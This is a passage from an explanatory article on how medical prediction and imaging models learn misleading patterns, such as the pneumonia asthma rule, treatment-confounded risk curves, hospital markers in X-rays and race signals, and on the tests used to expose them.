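Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. A group based mainly at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify patients who could safely be treated at home, which would cost less and be more comfortable for most people. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) fitted eight models to the records of 9,847 adults and tested them on another 4,352. All the patients had been in hospital, and about 11% died.

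One of the eight methods produced readable if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that classes a patient as low-risk if they are under 23 and their blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5. The program generated many such rules and chose a set that kept the weighted total of mistakes low. It could count calling a dying patient low-risk as up to 80 times worse than the opposite mistake. But this weighting does not prevent the program from learning a misleading rule that fits the records well, and it learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

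Physicians consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers took the rule to the project's doctors. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They reasoned that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then admit them at once, perhaps straight to intensive care, and the treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) states as fact that these patients usually went directly to intensive care. Neither account gives the number who did, so the explanation is best read as the doctors' informed judgment.

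The rule also broke an assumption the whole project relied on. Cooper and colleagues had data only on inpatients, so they assumed that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They acknowledged this assumption and explained why they couldn't avoid it. The ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but such a trial would send some severely ill people home.

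### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a group of hospitals has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom have asthma. The hospitals put all the patients with asthma in intensive care, where 5% of them die. If they had stayed at home, 20% would have died. The other 9,000 patients receive ordinary hospital care, and 11% of them die.

The records therefore contain 50 deaths among the patients with asthma and 990 among the rest. A model that fits these records as closely as possible will predict a 5% risk for someone with asthma and 11% for anyone else. If the hospitals use the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, they will send home all the patients with asthma and nobody else, and 200 of those 1,000 people will die instead of 50.

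Testing the model on more records would not have prevented this. Among patients left out of the training data, 5% of those with asthma would have died, as the model predicted. External validation would also have missed the problem if the other hospitals treated asthma just as intensively. The prediction is correct for patients who receive the usual care, but hospitals need to know what would happen without that care.

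The distortion doesn't require every patient with asthma to receive intensive care. If a share s of them do, then

recorded risk = s × 5% + (1 − s) × 20%

The recorded risk falls below the other patients' 11% when s is above 60%. If s is 50%, the recorded risk is 12.5%, so the model correctly predicts a higher risk for patients with asthma but greatly understates the 20% risk at home. That error might be harder to catch than the original rule, because a physician who expected asthma to raise the risk would see nothing odd.

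Whether the 5% figure is an error depends on how it is used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting how many customers will die under normal care should want a model that includes the asthma effect. The same model is unsafe for deciding whom to admit.

### Why the project shelved its neural network

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients is the AUC (area under the curve), which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. On one dataset, a neural network reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The researchers nevertheless judged the network too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

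The researchers could have corrected the asthma pattern in the network. Caruana and colleagues list several ways, such as retraining it without asthma patients. The researchers worried more about what else the network had learned. If the rule program had found the asthma pattern, the network had surely found it too, and because it was more accurate, it might have picked up others. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, in which case the network might recommend sending them home. Nobody could check by looking through its thousands of adjustable numbers. The logistic regression had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

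The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 overstates how much accuracy the project had to give up for a readable model. The figures match a comparison in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which used a second dataset of 2,287 people treated at home or in hospital. The outcomes to be predicted included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. The network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774, but a readable set of rules scored 0.851, and the difference between the rules and the network was not statistically significant. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on fewer patients, and the researchers suspected that its way of selecting variables had caused the later drop. On the larger inpatient dataset, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

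### A model that clinicians can edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 inpatient records with a type of intelligible model called a generalised additive model. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, it has the form

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each xⱼ is one of 46 features, such as age, temperature or a history of asthma, and fⱼ is a curve that shows how many points each value of that feature adds or subtracts. The last sum covers pairs of features whose combined effect differs from their separate effects added together. The fitting procedure kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gave the model 56 terms. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

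A patient with a 10% risk of death has a total of about −2.2 points. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to 23% or more.

The table gives the AUC of five methods on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For that task, the researchers trained the models on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to interpret.

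| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on the first task and practically tied for first on the second, so making the model intelligible did not measurably reduce accuracy on either task. These results are for records laid out as a table of measurements. A scan has no comparable list of features whose curves a physician could inspect one by one.

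The new model again gave patients with asthma a lower risk, but the researchers could see the asthma term and change it. A clinician can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting a term does not raise or lower predictions overall, because the fitting procedure centres each term so that its average over the training patients is zero.

However, deleting the term only partly corrects the model. In the invented example, the model gives patients with asthma 0.85 points fewer than the others. Without the term, their predicted risk would be roughly the average, about 10%, which is still only half their risk at home. A correct term would give them 0.70 points more than the others, but nobody can estimate that number from the records because every patient with asthma received intensive care. Caruana described the same problem to the North Carolina Medical Journal,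 explaining that if a hospital gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, nobody can learn the risk of withholding aspirin from its data. A clinician who redraws the curve therefore has to rely on medical knowledge or evidence from elsewhere.

Leaving the asthma variable out of the training data does not solve the problem. The 46 features also included wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a model could learn part of the misleading pattern from those instead. Caruana therefore recommends keeping such variables in the data and editing the trained model.

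This depends on someone recognising that a term is wrong, which was easy for asthma. The 2015 model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected early and aggressive care was again the reason. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule program, although readable, had not produced rules about them. Longer models are even harder to check, and the one that predicted hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms.

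Some surprising terms may also be correct. In the pneumonia model, cancer was most dangerous in the youngest adults, which the researchers thought probably reflected the difference between childhood and adult cancers. Risk also jumped at about 67, perhaps because activity and health insurance change at retirement, and again at 86, which could be an artefact. A clinician who deleted every surprising term would remove real discoveries along with the mistakes.

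Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong" for its intended use. He was giving an impression rather than a count, and he has spent years developing intelligible models as an alternative. But the pneumonia data alone contained at least three suspicious patterns, and the project's doctors knew of only one when they had to decide whether to use the network.

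### Jumps and reversals in risk curves

Treatment can leave marks on risk curves, which researchers can use to learn how hospitals treat people. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) began with the same pneumonia records. After adjusting for the other recorded features, they found that the odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. They then searched the risk curves of laboratory values and other measurements for two shapes that biology alone would rarely produce.

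The first pattern is a jump, or sudden change in risk. The danger from a failing organ should rise gradually, but doctors often start treatment when a test result crosses a round number. In simulations, when doctors followed a strict threshold that was set too high, untreated patients just below it were at high risk, and risk dropped suddenly where treatment began. The second pattern is a reversal, in which risk rises, peaks and then falls as the test result gets worse. It appeared when doctors followed the threshold only loosely, so that the chance of treatment increased gradually.

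To test for a jump, Lengerich and colleagues replace the step in the fitted curve f with a straight line between the neighbouring points, which gives a second curve f̃. They then compare how well the two account for the patients' actual outcomes Y, given their features X:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

A large positive T means the step fits the data better than the smooth line. The method for finding reversals records whether each segment of the curve slopes up or down, then uses changepoint detection, a statistical method, to find where the direction switches. It counts only peaks, because a valley usually marks the healthy range of a test. Refitting the model on 100 random resamples of the patients indicates how much each result could be due to chance.

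They applied the method to three collections of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which together span three decades: MIMIC-II (24,509 hospitalisations), MIMIC-III (27,349) and MIMIC-IV (76,540). In all three, risk was low when sodium in the blood was in the healthy range of 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre. It rose at higher levels, as physicians would expect, but started to fall at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In MIMIC-IV, staff also gave more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium levels of about 150 or higher.

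Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In MIMIC-IV, the risk was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre and fell sharply at higher levels. This reversal was weaker in the older MIMIC-III data. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for very ill patients, rose steeply at a creatinine level of 3 and again at 6.

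A model trained on these records would rate a patient with a creatinine of 7 as safer than one with a creatinine of 4. If staff used the model to decide who should get dialysis, they could withdraw dialysis from the patients it was keeping alive. A policy trained on past treatment decisions could lead to the same mistake.

The same peak may also point to people who receive too little treatment. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that if dialysis has reduced the risk for the worst-affected patients, wider use might help those with moderately high creatinine. They also think doctors may be undertreating mildly raised sodium. If so, the surprising output is wrong about who is in danger but can still help someone review the hospital's treatment thresholds.

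The curve alone can't establish that the second reading is correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that untreated patients have a 30% risk of death at a creatinine of 4 and a 40% risk at 7, and that dialysis halves both. If 20% of the first group and 90% of the second receive it, the recorded risks are 27% and 22%, which reverses their order. Treating everyone in the first group would cut their risk to 15%. But the recorded risk would also be 27% if their untreated risk were 27% and dialysis did nothing for them. In that case, treating more of them would expose them to complications without saving anyone.

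The fall in risk may have other explanations. Some patients with very high creatinine may be stable on long-term dialysis, while some with lower values may have kidneys that are failing quickly. The treatment data, which come only from MIMIC-IV, show that dialysis becomes more common at about the levels where risk falls, but not that dialysis caused the fall. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that proof would require prospective studies, and that some apparent jumps may be due to a shortage of patients at certain values.

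The researchers also compared records over time, with somewhat encouraging results. The sharp increases in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 in the oldest records became smoother in later ones, and a steep rise linked to blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney trouble, shrank. The researchers attribute these changes to better practice, which is plausible, but many other things about intensive care and its patients changed over the same decades.

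### Predictions that make themselves true

If hospitals had used the asthma rule to send people home, the harm would eventually have shown up in the data, because the model would have predicted a 5% death rate and staff would have counted 20%. But a prediction can change care in ways that make the model look better while patients do worse.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. To reduce overtreatment, it adopts a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and it stops treating patients with a poor prognosis. These are the patients with fast-growing tumours. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the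 people who benefit most.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and that with radiotherapy 40% of them survive six months, compared with 60% of those with slow-growing tumours. The model's AUC is 0.60. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. Survival now differs more between the two groups, so the AUC rises to 0.71, although 20 more of every 100 patients in the fast-growing group die within six months. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

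In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) discuss patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. A patient's death then matches the prediction, even if they would have recovered with continued life support.

Retraining can reinforce the error. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO has improved in the meantime, the hospital has no records of similar patients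 who received the improved treatment.

A successful model can instead look inaccurate. If an alarm for septic shock prompts doctors to give fluids in time, fewer of the flagged patients go into shock, and the alarm appears to have overestimated their risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore warn that a hospital could abandon a helpful model because its accuracy had dropped.

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that, for example, 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then either the treatments did not change or the changes had no effect on the outcome. Any model that makes care better or worse must therefore lose some calibration. Their proofs cover a simple case, with a single yes-or-no feature and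 a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one, so the exact results may not carry over to more complicated practice.

To find out whether a model helps, they recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Cooper and colleagues suggested such a trial for pneumonia in 1997. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Another option is to train models to predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. With ordinary records, this requires the strong assumption that the data include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Even that assumption would not have been enough for the invented patients with asthma, because all of them received intensive care, leaving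 nobody in the records to compare them with.

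## Spurious cues in medical images and the tests that expose them

The doctors on the pneumonia project could object to the asthma rule because a program had printed it in words. An image classifier provides no readable rule, so researchers have to infer what it relies on from how its output changes with the hospital, image or patient group. They can also use explanation software, which has its own problems.

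### Testing at another hospital

A cue peculiar to one hospital should stop working elsewhere, so external validation should expose it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two sources but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

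Much of the network's AUC of 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached an AUC of 0.861, because most people with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most people without it came from the NIH. When the researchers scored the network on each hospital separately, where recognizing the hospital can't help, its AUC fell to 0.805 and 0.733. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

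Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue, using training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. With pneumonia in 5% of both halves, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With pneumonia in 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The stronger cue made the model look much better in internal tests but perform worse in Indiana.

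It is less clear that the cue harmed the original model. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than models trained on the NIH data alone (0.725) or the Mount Sinai data alone (0.756), although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the difference could be due to chance. The main problem was the 0.931 score, which would have made a buyer in Indiana far too confident in the model.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, several groups built COVID-19 detectors using positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The models did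 very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the original images, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

A drop like this can have causes other than a spurious cue. Patients at the new hospital may be sicker, or its doctors may define the disease differently. At Mount Sinai, for instance, the labelling software counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. DeGrave and colleagues checked one such explanation by counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them, but the gap remained.

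Performance that holds up at a new hospital is also hard to interpret, because some spurious cues work at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If infected patients are more often men, or more often too ill to stand for the usual view, a detector could exploit this anywhere. The models kept only half their performance in Spain, and if any of that came from these shared cues, less than half came from detecting the disease itself. Similarly, EchoNext-Mini's modest drop in Boston doesn't show which features of the heart tracing it uses.

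### Changing the suspected cue

Researchers can test a suspected cue by adding it to an image or removing it and checking whether the output changes. Surgeons and dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin beside a mole they plan to remove, so ink in training photographs may be correlated with cancer. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues found that a melanoma classifier rated several benign moles as more dangerous when there were markings next to them, and that its specificity dropped significantly. A dermatologist who marks a mole before photographing it could therefore cause an unexpected melanoma warning.

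DeGrave and colleagues did a similar experiment with the markers that technicians place on X-rays to distinguish left from right. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative sources. The researchers swapped the patches containing the markers between one positive and one negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. A rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million, which is enough to turn a predicted probability of 0.01% into 99%.

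Any edit might change a model's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

These edits give direct evidence that a cue affects the output, since the patient's lungs stay the same. However, the published figures describe individual images, so it isn't clear how often a marker determines the result. Researchers also have to suspect a cue before they can test it, and they can't easily remove properties like sharpness and contrast, which affect the whole image.

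Researchers can look for such properties in the training data instead. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each test for one possible cue. If a detector for sharpness can separate positive from negative images better than chance, a diagnostic model could also use sharpness to separate them. In COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, both sharpness and contrast were usable cues. The researchers found that neither was usable in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method can warn a developer before training begins, but it can't establish whether a finished model uses the cue.

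### Scoring patients who lack the cue

Treatment can leave a visible cue in an image, which is another form of confounding by treatment. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs therefore show a drain, which may be much easier to detect than the collapse.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images by whether a drain was present and scored the model separately on each group.

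| Pneumothorax cases in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain (20% of cases) | 0.77 |

The model's positive results were also more reliable in the group with drains (90% correct) than in the group without them (60%). This weakness doesn't show in the overall AUC because most of the test cases had already received treatment. An emergency physician needs help with the untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal. If the physician suspects a collapse and the model finds none, the missing drain may be the reason. As with the asthma rule, external validation might not reveal the problem, because doctors use chest drains everywhere, as Zech and colleagues point out.

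The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 may mean that the model was detecting drains, but the untreated cases may also have been harder to see, because doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without a drain. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by digitally removing the drains from X-rays of treated patients and running the model on them again. Either way, the model is much less accurate for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

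Scoring by subgroup depends on someone thinking of the right subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that professional bodies could list important ones in advance. In another test set, a radiologist labelled the types of hip fracture, which showed that a model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% detected only 90.0% of subtle fractures, although there were just 38 of them. A computer can also sort images into clusters using the model's internal features and compare the error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the patients in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method failed to separate the important subgroups in a collection of limb X-rays.

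### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a coloured overlay that is meant to show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. In the simplest version, the computer first runs the image x through the model to get a score S, such as the score for pneumonia. It then calculates how much S would change if each pixel became slightly brighter while the others stayed the same. This gives one number per pixel:

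E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The software colours the pixels with the largest values most strongly. These values describe only very small changes, however, and a model that is already confident may barely respond to them. A method called integrated gradients addresses this by starting from a baseline image x₀, often plain black, and changing it gradually into the real one:

E(x) = (x − x₀) × (average of ∂S/∂x along the way from x₀ to x)

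Multiplying by x − x₀ can make the map look more meaningful than it is. A pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero, whatever the model has learned. With a black baseline, the background of a white handwritten digit stays blank and the strokes light up. A viewer would think the model had focused on the digit, although a model with random weights could produce much the same outline.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much several kinds of saliency map depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the labels but did no better than chance on new images. An informative map should change greatly in both cases.

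Maps made with guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Some maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network, but the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the answer no longer matched the original. Maps from the simple gradient and GradCAM did change, as they should. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods fully passed.

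These networks classified everyday photographs, digits and clothing, and the results may depend on the type of image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version of the test that uses combinations of objects. Guided backpropagation passes that version. Passing shows only that a map responds to the model's weights, and a physician may still misinterpret it.

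DeGrave and colleagues applied a method related to integrated gradients to their COVID-19 models. The resulting maps highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. This would have been fairly weak evidence on its own, given the weaknesses of such maps, but the marker swap made it convincing.

Researchers disagree about how much to expect from these methods. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that hospitals should require explainable AI before using a model. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued in 2021 that existing methods are unlikely to bring the promised trust, transparency or reduction in bias to decisions about individual patients. The two positions partly concern different uses. A developer can look at maps of hundreds of X-rays, notice that the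 corners are often highlighted and run an experiment, but a physician with one patient and one map can't, and a map centred on the lungs might give false reassurance.

### Counterfactual images

A saliency map can mark a region without showing which of its features affected the classifier's answer. A counterfactual image is a real image redrawn so that the classifier gives a different answer. People can compare the two images to see what changed.

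DeGrave and colleagues altered X-rays with a pair of neural networks. The first learned to turn COVID-negative X-rays into images that another program couldn't distinguish from positive ones, and the second learned the reverse. Training also required an image converted in one direction and back to match the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The COVID-19 detectors' predictions reliably changed on the altered images, which suggests that the alterations covered most of the image features the detectors used.

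DeGrave later worked with dermatologists on *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), which applied the approach to classifiers that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking spots. A generative model altered skin images in ways that changed a classifier's output, and the dermatologists described the differences. For example, if the mole becomes darker and more irregular as the melanoma score rises, the classifier is probably using a sign that dermatologists also use. If the mole stays the same while the skin around it changes colour, the dermatologists have found a cue to investigate. The dermatologists are needed because the software can't determine which differences are medically relevant. According to Stanford HAI, developers could use similar audits in radiology and pathology.

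In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal scans, eye specialists could hardly tell generated images from real ones. But a realistic image doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. If two features usually occur together in the training images, the generator may alter both even though the classifier uses only one. Physicians would then have to change each feature separately to find out which. They also can't name differences that are invisible to them.

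### Race as a signal in X-rays

Patients' race is the best-known example of a signal that computers can find in images but radiologists can't. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) from chest X-rays. They used three collections covering about 209,000 patients and tested each network on the collections it had not been trained on. The AUC for each racial group was between 0.91 and 0.98 in these tests.

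They tested how the networks did this and ruled out the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, recorded diseases gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. The networks didn't need any single region of the image, and one-ninth of an image was usually enough. Some networks succeeded even on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

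Later studies partly explain how AI predicts race from chest X-rays. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), experts compared generated X-rays and named three features that affected a race classifier: the appearance of the bones, the height of the collarbones relative to the lungs, and the volume of the upper lungs. They warned that social and environmental differences might confound the lung finding. Imaging practice may also contribute, since in the same data the beam had entered from the back in 31% of Black patients' X-rays and 24% of White patients'. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found that such technical factors influence the prediction and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, predictions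 of race from heart ultrasound videos were less accurate than those from X-rays, transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders.

X-rays do contain a signal of a patient's race, but nobody has fully explained it. Race in these studies is a social category that patients chose for themselves, so the signal is not a medical finding. It can still lead to a wrong diagnosis if the training records are worse for one group than for another.

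Suppose that 10% of the patients in groups A and B have a certain disease, but doctors have missed half the cases in group B. The records then show 10% in group A and 5% in group B. A model that can tell the groups apart will start from a lower risk for group B. If a shadow on the lung multiplies the odds of disease by five, the model will give a patient with that shadow a risk of 36% in group A and 21% in group B. If the hospital investigates everyone above 30%, it will send the patient from group B home. Checking the model against the same records would not reveal the problem, because they list the missed patients as healthy. (The figures are invented.)

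Gichoya and colleagues did not show that diagnostic models make this error, and they state that their study established no new disparities. Yang, Zhang and colleagues came closer to showing it in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and measured how well each model's internal features predicted age, sex and race. Models that carried more of this information tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. For race, the correlation was 0.71 when the task was detecting fluid around the lungs. This suggests that the models use the information but does not prove it, because a model can carry information without using it.

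Special training methods reduced the fairness gaps on new patients from Boston, but the improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. A model that its developer has corrected at one hospital may therefore still be unfair to patients at another.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

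Recent audits indicate that these problems persist in newer kinds of model. Vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, so they don't need separate disease labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one called CheXzero. On 666 X-rays that three radiologists had also read, it was about as accurate as they were at detecting several conditions, but its rate of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. On the much larger Boston collection, it more often gave a false all-clear to women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40.

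CheXzero's developers had not trained it to recognise race, yet its internal features predicted whether a patient was Black with an AUC of 0.78. The radiologists did little better than chance at the same task. The audit did not prove that the race signal caused the missed diagnoses. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) points out that, in earlier X-ray models, underdiagnosis of Black patients tended to disappear once researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

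*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern like the invented example above. If a model lowers all of group B's scores by the same amount, it still ranks the patients within group B correctly, but a threshold shared by both groups will miss more of group B's disease. The researchers built 117 chest X-ray models and tested them at two hospitals that had recorded race. No model showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital, but at one hospital 107 models had significantly different false-positive rates between racial groups, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 models did, with a median gap of 6.

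The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed disease. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, although they did not test any correction. Their results can't establish why the scores differ. Possible reasons include race itself, the way technicians image each group and real differences in how common a disease is. The pattern appeared even in models built on a network with random, untrained weights, so it doesn't seem to require sophisticated image recognition.

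*RadDiff* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on 15,000 chest X-rays underdiagnosed Asian patients relative to White patients because it relied on contextual cues instead of anatomy. *The Case for Local AI Development*, a 2026 viewpoint about detecting tuberculosis and silicosis in former miners in southern Africa, lists reliance on spurious cues among the reasons that imported systems may perform poorly there. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that adding data does not necessarily help and recommends checking the images before training. The audits by Yang, Lotfinia and their colleagues examined research models, largely on the same few public collections, so they can't establish how common such failures are in the products that hospitals buy.

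The subgroup test's main weakness also remains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that the groups in which a model fails often don't match developers' information about patients. A hospital can compare results by age, sex and race and still miss a failure that depends on how a particular scanner processed the image. Automatic clustering may not find it either. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so the features used for clustering may no longer contain the difference that caused the errors.

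## Surprising outputs that later evidence supported

The same training procedure can teach a model to rely on a chest drain or on a sign of disease that nobody has described. Only evidence from outside the model can show which one it has learned. An unexpected pattern is a candidate finding when it predicts something in the data it came from, and becomes a validated finding when it also holds up in external validation. Even then, a trial is usually needed to show that acting on the pattern helps patients.

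### The tissue around breast tumours

Pathologists grade a breast cancer by scoring how much the cancer cells still form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei look and how many are dividing. The method dates from 1928 and has changed little. It covers only the epithelium, the layer of cells in which the cancer arises, and leaves out the stroma, the supporting tissue around it.

*Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (Beck, Sangoi and colleagues, 2011) describes C-Path, a program that divided each microscope image into epithelium and stroma and took 6,642 measurements, rather than starting from pathologists' usual list of features. The researchers fitted a model to predict which of 248 Dutch patients would be alive after five years, and tested it on 286 patients from a Vancouver hospital. After adjustment for grade, tumour size, age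 and other factors, the hazard ratio for death, which compares death rates between patients with different C-Path scores, was 1.78 in the Dutch patients and 1.54 in the Vancouver patients. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

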